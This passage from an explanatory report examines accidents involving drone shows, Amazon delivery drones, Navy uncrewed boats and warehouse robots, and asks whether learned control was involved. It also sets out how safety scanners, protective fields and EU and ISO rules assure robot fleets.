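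Two other errors had reduced the protection for spectators. The show was rotated 7° from its planned position, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. A 7° rotation moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m. The operator had also set the fence to 5 m instead of its usual 1 m, which reduced the safety area further.

The pilot decided that stopping the show would be more dangerous than letting it finish, and the remaining drones landed normally. Investigators and the operator, Sky Elements, accounted for about 48 affected drones, roughly a tenth of the fleet. The preliminary report does not give a final cause, but the failures it describes are in conventional launch software and human checks. Sky Elements proposed more preparation time, extra training and a second senior person to confirm each launch step.

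Nearly nine times as many drones were lost in Melbourne as in Orlando, but the Orlando drones were closer to people, so the number of drones lost is a poor measure of harm. Wind in Melbourne and a missing file in Orlando each affected many drones at once, which makes both accidents common-cause failures. A status light on each drone cannot show that the whole fleet has the wrong plan, so a launch check also has to compare the loaded paths with the approved ones.

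A learned policy that sensed nearby drones might have prevented some of the Orlando collisions. It could not have kept the Melbourne drones in place once their motors were at full power, although a well-designed policy might have turned them back sooner.

### Two Amazon drones that "landed" in mid-air

Delivery drones have to deal with traffic, buildings and customers' gardens, so they make more decisions in flight than show drones do. Amazon's MK30 has six propellers and carries packages of up to 5 lb. The drone itself weighs more than 80 lb, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*.

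On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new MK30 software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone cut power to all its propellers 217 ft above the ground and fell, and another did the same four minutes later at 183 ft. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that false readings from the laser sensors had led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground.

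The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. Accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. If rain caused the fault, Amazon could have kept the drones safe by excluding wet weather from their operational design domain, but if the air was dry, that limit would not have helped.

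The earlier model had a backup landing sensor that the MK30 lacked. A drone falls if its motors stop in the air, so stopping them is a good candidate for a rule that requires two independent sensors to agree first. Amazon says that the MK30 has redundant navigation and control, but redundancy offers little protection when one update can corrupt the altitude estimate on every drone. The crashes happened at a test range, away from the public. It is unclear from the records whether any of the software that estimated altitude was learned.

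Amazon paused commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them in April. It said the pause was mainly to deal with dust in Arizona, which it had found could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. Drones also collided twice at Pendleton, in September 2024 during tests with a failed engine and in February 2025. FLYING's account gives no cause for either collision.

### One crane, two drones, nine minutes

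On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, gives the sequence:

1. The crane arrived on its truck at 5:30, with its boom still down.
2. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 and saw no obstruction.
3. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, to about 197 ft.
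4. The first drone left the delivery centre at 9:47 on a route planned at about 200 ft, and hit the crane 99 seconds later.
5. The crane operator stopped work to look at the damage. A second drone hit the stationary crane at about 9:58, as NTSB Reports records.

Amazon's procedure was to scan for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane could stand in a flight path for hours before the next scan. The height of the impacts is uncertain. The first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 ft, but the crane operator estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 ft.

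For a fleet, the second crash is more serious than the first. If that drone was outbound on a similar route, it took off about seven minutes after the first had crashed. Losing contact with one drone should close the route until someone knows why. This rule needs no machine learning, and at Amazon's flight rates it would have to take effect within minutes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem.

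Amazon says its Detect-and-Avoid system lets each drone see its surroundings and make its own decisions in flight. It has also said that the MK30's perception system uses trained algorithms, so this accident may have involved a learned component. It is unclear from the public narrative whether the system failed to detect the crane, detected it too late, or detected it and chose a bad response. Nobody was hurt, although a battery caught fire. The crane operator lowered the crane to remove the hazard, and Amazon stopped flights in the area for two days. Amazon said its drones were not at fault and added inspections to look for cranes.

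### The same kind of cable, a year apart

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing after a delivery in Waco, Texas, damaging its propellers. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, a backup procedure in which the drone uses its own sensors to find clear ground and lands there. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided the event was too minor to open its own investigation.

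On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in suburban Detroit, again while climbing away from a delivery. In *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026), the customer describes realising that the drone was under a wire and about to rise into it. This time the drone lost a propeller, crashed onto a garage roof and became tangled in power lines. The FAA is investigating, as is the NTSB, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

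Cameras and lasers have trouble detecting thin cables, especially from directly below. The drones had reached both delivery points without hitting the cables, so going back up the way they came down might have been safer than climbing straight up, provided the wind had not pushed them sideways. It is not publicly known whether a trained detector missed the cables. The second accident shows that whatever Amazon changed after Waco did not remove the hazard.

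In February 2026, between the two cable strikes, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. According to FLYING, this crash and the earlier ones raise concerns about how well the contingent-landing system works. Industry groups, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, cite the failures to argue against the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule. The cause has not been disclosed, including whether the part that failed was learned.

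### How often do delivery drones crash?

Crash counts mean little without the number of flights. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026), said the company's drones made nearly 6,000 flights a day and had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year".

The two 2026 crashes described above, in Richardson and Detroit, amount to one per 100,000 deliveries if Amazon made 200,000 deliveries that year, or one per 450,000 if it made 900,000. Assuming one flight per delivery, even the lower rate would mean a crash about every 11 weeks at 6,000 flights a day. The true rate could be higher, because minor crashes may never reach the news. Two crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. With 200,000 deliveries, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about one per 32,000 deliveries.

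Amazon's original test programme for the MK30 was unlikely to reveal rare faults. It covered 1,070 hours and more than 6,300 flights, about as many flights as the fleet now makes in a day. A fault that causes one crash in 100,000 flights would have had only a 6% chance of causing a crash during the tests.

Wing and Zipline, which have been delivering for longer, had together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025, according to FLYING. Zipline said in 2025 that its drones had flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of about one serious injury per 33 million miles, if the flights are representative and the failures independent.

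The companies supply these totals themselves, and the injury counts leave out crashes that hurt no one. Many of Zipline's flights have crossed thinly populated countryside, where a drone can come down under its parachute in an empty field without injuring anyone. Wing has also had failures without injuries. In September 2022, one of its drones landed on power lines near Brisbane, and the local electricity company, Energex, said about 2,000 homes lost power.

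These numbers therefore don't show that Wing or Zipline has a safer controller than Amazon. The three companies fly different aircraft over different places, and a fair comparison would require counting every crash, forced landing and near miss in the same way and dividing by flight hours. The totals also don't separate flights on which a learned function made a safety decision from flights on which none did.

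### Boats that collided in US Navy tests

Military accounts are harder to assess because "swarm" can refer to several functions. In shared targeting, machines exchange information about targets and divide the attacks among themselves. Formation control keeps them in a chosen arrangement, and collision avoidance keeps them from hitting one another. A group can do one of these well and another badly or not at all.

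The clearest publicly reported collision involved two uncrewed boats in a US Navy test off California in July 2025. Reuters reported the following month that one boat had stalled and, while officials were trying to fix the software, the other ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea Technologies.

A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers pulled its captain from the water. A person familiar with the tests told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

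This account is anonymous and not from an official investigation, so the causes are less certain than in Melbourne. It points to a failure that tests of a policy alone would miss, because the policy may choose the right command while the boat's own software ignores it, delays it or carries out an old one. Standing still did not keep the stalled boat safe, as with the braking drone in the section on backup controllers. It is unclear from either account whether the faulty software was learned.

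### What is known about swarms in Ukraine

Ukraine has used small groups of drones that coordinate some of their actions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one unit said it had used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, more than 100 times. A typical group had one drone to scout the route and two to carry bombs. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones set the timing and order of their strikes. The largest group used in combat had eight drones, and the company had tested a group of 25.

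This is evidence of shared targeting and timing, but not of learned collision avoidance in a dense swarm, because three drones can stay apart by flying at different heights. The report gives no figures for collisions between drones, and the drones' rules for keeping apart are undisclosed.

In terminal guidance, a drone's own software follows a target over the last part of the flight, after jamming has cut the pilot's link. This is also often described as swarming, although each drone can do it alone. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures don't show how often the software chose the wrong object or endangered people nearby.

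Accident rates from the war would be hard to interpret even if armies published them. When a drone disappears, the cause may be gunfire, jamming, a flat battery or a collision with another drone, and often nobody recovers the wreck.

### Which accidents involved learned control?

| Case | What failed | What limited or spread the harm | Failing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne show, 2023 | Wind checks; motors could not hold position | Closed harbour limited it; shared exposure to wind spread it | Conventional |
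| Orlando show, 2024 | Flight paths not sent; show rotated | Fence too near the audience spread it | Conventional |
| Amazon, Oregon, 2024 | Altitude reading after an update | Test range limited it; shared software spread it | Undisclosed |
| US Navy boats, 2025 | Software and communication, by one account | Rescue of the captain limited it; a second moving boat spread it | Undisclosed |
| Amazon, Arizona, 2025 | Crane not noticed or not avoided | Lowering the crane limited it; continued flights spread it | Undisclosed |
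| Amazon, Waco, 2025 | Cable not avoided | Contingent landing limited it | Undisclosed |
| Amazon, Richardson, 2026 | Unknown; drone hit a building | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Sydney show, 2026 | Under investigation, possibly the data link | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Amazon, Detroit, 2026 | Cable not avoided | Lost propeller and power lines spread it | Undisclosed |

In only two of the nine cases is the public record clear enough to tell whether the failing parts were learned or conventional, and in both they were conventional. The other seven may or may not have involved learned control. Amazon's drones are the most likely to have relied on a learned part, because the company says it trained their perception algorithms. But perception algorithms do not choose each movement, and it is unclear from Amazon's public descriptions how much of the steering is learned.

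None of these cases tests the kind of controller that Chiu and colleagues or Choi and colleagues flew, in which every drone in a dense group steers by a shared policy. Commercial delivery drones mostly fly separately, show drones follow fixed paths, and the Ukrainian groups were small. Long delivery records therefore provide almost no evidence about how often drones in such a swarm would collide.

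Accident reports could close part of this gap with little extra work. The published record of the first Arizona crash lists the temperature, the air pressure, and the number of engines and seats, but not the software version, which functions were trained, or what the drone's sensors had detected before the impact. With those three entries, investigators could begin to count failures of learned control separately from other failures.

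## How are fleets of ground robots assured?

Warehouse operators usually separate the software that plans the robots' movements from the equipment that protects people. Fleet software assigns jobs and routes, while each robot that works near people carries a certified laser scanner and brake circuit, which stop it near a person whatever the fleet software commands. Companies have so far used learning mainly for planning, where a mistake is more likely to cause a traffic jam than an injury. This separation protects people better than it protects robots from one another, and it works less well on pavements, where a stopped robot can be a hazard.

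### A planner and a brake

When an order arrives, the fleet software chooses a robot, plans its route and reserves each stretch of floor before the robot enters it. Other robots wait until that stretch is free.

The safety scanner works independently of the plan. It sweeps a laser beam across a plane in front of the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers define a protective field within that plane. If anything enters the field, the scanner signals the brake circuit, which cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. Fabrico, a vendor that publishes guidance on these robots, describes a larger warning field around the protective one, where the robot slows down and alerts people nearby if something enters. This is a form of runtime assurance with a very simple backup.

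Engineers call such equipment "safety-rated" when they have shown how rarely it fails dangerously. A common requirement is Performance Level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, the duplication of critical parts and the self-tests that catch faults. A fleet of 1,000 robots right at this limit would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks, but the failure would hurt someone only if a person was in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

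This calculation doesn't work for a neural network that recognises people. The network can miss someone in an unusual pose even when no component has broken, so component failure rates can't be used to estimate how often this will happen.

### How long does the protective field have to be?

The field must be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop. If v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time of the scanner and brakes, and a the braking rate, then

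field length = v·t + v²/(2a) + margin

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 2 m/s² and has a margin of 0.2 m to cover measurement errors and brake wear. It travels 0.6 m before the brakes act and another 1.0 m while braking, so the field must be 1.8 m long. At 1 m/s, 0.75 m is enough. Many robots therefore switch to a shorter field when they slow down, which lets them turn into narrow aisles without stopping for the shelves.

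The result depends on the floor and the load. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs a field of 2.8 m. With the original 1.8 m field, it would reach a person at about 1.3 m/s.

The formula also assumes that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would reach it while it was still moving at about that speed. The warning field reduces this risk by slowing the robot earlier, and most people stop or step aside when they see a robot coming. The scanner therefore guarantees only that the robot will not drive into a stationary person.

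### Why two robots can still collide

A field that is long enough for a stationary person is too short for an oncoming robot. If two of these robots meet head-on, they detect each other when they are 1.8 m apart. Each needs 1.6 m to stop, so together they need 3.2 m, and they collide at about 1.7 m/s each. Doubling the field would prevent this, but robots in a busy warehouse would then constantly stop for one another.

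Separation between robots therefore depends mostly on the reservations in the fleet software, which usually has no safety rating. Operators accept this because a collision between two robots on a floor with no people on it damages only property. In many large warehouses, a fence keeps people off the robots' floor, and opening a gate stops the robots inside. A learned planner that also controlled the reservations could cause collisions that the scanners would not prevent.

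### What Amazon's DeepFleet predicts

In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities, and it introduced a set of learned models called DeepFleet to coordinate them. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four versions. The most accurate one predicts a robot's next action from data on that robot, the 30 robots nearest to it, and nearby objects and floor markers. Repeating this for every robot produces a traffic forecast for the whole floor. The model learned from about 5 million robot-hours of warehouse records.

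Amazon tested 60-second forecasts of robots' paths on seven warehouse floors that it had left out of training. The predicted paths were 8.7 m from the real ones on average, even after software aligned their timing to minimise the distance. That error makes the forecasts useless for keeping robots apart. But the model's estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%, accurate enough to warn of a traffic jam.

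The forecasts contain no collisions because a hand-written rule in the simulator prevents them. If two robots are about to enter the same space, the simulator lets the first one reserve it and makes the other wait.

Amazon's descriptions of DeepFleet's role in operation are not fully consistent. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* reports that it can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making the fleet 10% more efficient, but later describes congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. The company's announcement described the 10% as an improvement in travel time. DeepFleet's forecasts most likely inform a conventional planner. Neither the article nor the paper explains how Amazon measured the gain.

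Amazon's descriptions of DeepFleet don't mention safety stops or list anything that DeepFleet may not override. If Amazon follows normal industry practice, a bad forecast can send a hundred robots into the same aisle but cannot release a brake or open a gate. Amazon could confirm this by publishing which commands its safety circuits accept.

The same question applies to newer ways of giving robots instructions. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. If the robot misunderstands a request, it may go to the wrong place, but it should not drive through anyone's protective field on the way.

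### Learning who goes first

Other research also leaves the final movements to conventional software. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a network by reinforcement learning to decide which robots get priority. The system works in a loop:

1. The network looks at the shortest path from each robot to its goals and proposes several priority orders.
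2. A conventional planner takes each order in turn. It plans the top robot's path first, then makes every later robot avoid the paths already planned.
3. The software chooses the order that scores best, with a heavy penalty for each robot that has no workable path.
4. If any conflicts remain, a repair step makes robots wait.
5. The robots carry out the first few moves, and the process starts again.

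A poor choice by the network can slow the warehouse down, but the repair step still prevents collisions within the planned period. It does not prevent deadlock, and can keep four robots in a square waiting forever if each needs to move into the next one's place. Zheng and colleagues report that deadlock was uncommon in their tests.

In simulation, the learned orders raised throughput by an average of 25% over the same planner with random orders. Unlike real robots, the simulated robots all move in step, one grid square at a time. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the system as still far from real-world deployment. Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

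### Traffic rules written by coding agents

Another approach is to have AI write the program that directs robot traffic, so that no AI model runs once the program is in use. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, to develop such a program for warehouses that use KNAPP equipment. The agents repeatedly changed the program, ran it in simulation and looked for bottlenecks. This took about 178 hours and cost roughly $4,800.

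In a simulated warehouse with 65 robots, the program completed 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own software. The gains were larger in most of the five other warehouses, but KNAPP had not tuned its software for those, so the comparison is less fair.

The program's upper layer looks for fast routes, and its lower layer approves a move only if the robots can still get back to a set of reserved positions from which every robot can eventually reach its goal. Eder and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the robots never collide and every job finishes unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. An early version was so strict that robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Most of the later work went into letting more robots move at once without losing the guarantee.

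The proof's model contains no people and assumes that a robot finishes every move it starts. A real robot may stop halfway because someone has walked into its protective field, so the software has to keep that space reserved until the robot moves again.

Learned behaviour can still be hard to check when it is expressed as readable code. Eder and colleagues acknowledge that the agents produced large, tangled programs that developers would find hard to audit. But as in the Simplex design, the safety proof depends only on the lower layer, so a reviewer can concentrate on that layer.

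### What ISO 3691-4 and R15.08 require

The main international standard for ground robots is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. This category includes autonomous mobile robots and older vehicles that follow fixed routes (ISO, 2023). According to the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021), the control system must manage speed, steering, stability and load safely, and some of these functions rely on the brakes and on detecting people.

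To check detection, testers place two cylinders in the robot's way. One is 200 mm across and 600 mm long, and the other is 70 mm across and 400 mm long, roughly the size of a torso and a lower leg. The robot must stop before it touches either. This is much easier to test than "recognise a person", because the scanner only has to detect that something is there. The standard does not cover whether the fleet software chose a sensible route. ISO (2026) has a revision of the standard in draft.

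The United States has its own standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Part 1 (2020) sets requirements for the manufacturer, and Part 2 (2023) sets requirements for the company that installs a fleet at a site. Separate requirements for installation matter because a robot that is safe on its own can become dangerous in a building with blind corners, ramps or narrow aisles. R15.08 also covers mobile robots that carry an arm. Stopping the wheels does not make these robots safe, because the arm can still hit someone.

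### When does a safety function count as "self-evolving"?

From 20 January 2027, machinery sold in the EU must comply with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It requires autonomous mobile machines either to work inside a protected enclosure or to detect nearby people and obstacles, and some may need to do both.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that always need an independent assessment. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

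The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or also those that learned only during development. The table shows where the difference matters.

| Learned part | Independent assessment on the narrow reading | On the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner on robots with a conventional scanner and brake | No | No |
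| Camera network with fixed weights that triggers the safety stop | No | Yes |
| Camera network that triggers the stop and keeps learning in service | Yes | Yes |

The broad reading makes more sense for safety, because a network with fixed weights can miss a person just as one that keeps learning can. On either reading, manufacturers have a strong incentive to keep learning out of the safety function, because a learned planner needs no special assessment if they do. That incentive is mostly helpful, but it could also discourage manufacturers from using cameras to detect an overhanging load or a person's outstretched arm, which a flat laser beam misses.

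### Do the AI Act's new dates affect robots?

The EU changed its AI Act in July 2026. Under the revised timetable, the rules for high-risk AI apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, however, the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has to write them.

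A manufacturer of warehouse robots should therefore plan for January 2027, not August 2028. Until the Commission adds its AI requirements, the manufacturer can design only to the Regulation's existing text. The December 2027 date could still matter to a warehouse operator, because the AI Act also treats some employment software as high-risk. This could include fleet software that assigns work to staff according to their individual behaviour.

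### The fire at Erith

Ocado, a British online supermarket, stores groceries in stacks beneath a large grid, and robots drive along the top to collect them. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at its warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. The London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that around 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived. Fifteen fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended, and they took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

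Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reported that the fire injured no one and damaged less than 1% of the grid. Sprinklers and other fire protection contained the damage. Ocado had added many of these measures after a safety review in 2019, the year a fire destroyed its Andover warehouse. An electrical fault in a battery charger caused the Andover fire, according to ESM Magazine.

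Ocado's statement does not give the cause of the collision, which could have been the planning software, a mechanical fault or something else. The accident shows that a collision between robots can start a fire that endangers people nowhere near them, so a safety case for a fenced floor is incomplete if it counts robot collisions only as property damage. Evacuation and sprinklers, which did not depend on the robots' controllers, protected the staff at Erith.

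### What injury figures measure

Published injury figures provide little information about collisions with robots. In 2020, the news organisation Reveal analysed Amazon's internal records and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. A later study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses but many more minor ones. The two analyses classified injuries and compared warehouses differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

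Both linked the additional injuries mainly to the pace and repetition of the work. When robots bring shelves to a worker, the worker walks less but lifts and reaches more often. A fleet can therefore have perfect protective fields and still contribute to injuries. A learned planner can also affect safety this way, even if it has no control over braking. If it delivers shelves 10% faster and managers raise targets to match, workers bear the extra strain. An operator who introduces such a planner should track strain injuries as well as collisions.

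### Why stopping makes assurance easier

A ground robot needs neither power nor knowledge of its position to stay where it is, so if a warehouse loses its radio network, every robot can brake in place. A hovering drone needs both, and the drones in Melbourne had no safe way to stop once the wind overpowered their motors.

Evidence that a robot's safety stop works lasts longer than evidence that its learned policy is safe. Retraining a route planner restarts its count of failure-free hours, but the assessment of the scanner, brakes and protective field remains valid as long as the new planner stays within the speeds and loads assumed in that assessment.

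When robots stop, operators usually lose time. MIT News reports that congestion or a collision can force a company to shut down a whole warehouse for hours. Operators therefore have a reason to shrink protective fields or switch them off in awkward places, so inspectors need to check the fields in use as well as those in the original design.

### Pavement robots have no fence

Delivery robots on pavements travel at about walking pace, and most can stop within a metre or two. But they share the pavement with dogs and with people, including children and wheelchair users, who have had no training and did not agree to work near robots. ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of public places.

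Stopping on a pavement can also put someone in danger. In October 2019, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh reported that a Starship robot had blocked the ramp from the road to the pavement, leaving her in the street as the traffic lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh suspended the robots' trials. The robot had not hit anyone, so a test that counted only collisions would have recorded a success. A safe stopping rule for pavements has to cover where the robot stops, so the robot must be able to recognise ramps, crossings and doorways.

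Other incidents involved movement. In September 2024, an Arizona State University employee reported that a Starship robot had knocked her down and then reversed towards her. That December, a Waymo driverless car hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at a street crossing in Los Angeles. These individual reports cannot be used to estimate an accident rate.

US states have mostly regulated ground robots by limiting their weight and speed. Virginia's first law, in 2017, allowed robots of up to 50 lb at 10 mph, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed 550 lb at 12 mph on pavements. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits carries about 16 times as much energy into a collision as one at Virginia's. Like a fence around a warehouse floor, a low limit reduces the harm from a bad decision without anyone having to examine the controller, but it doesn't help a person whose way is blocked by a robot.
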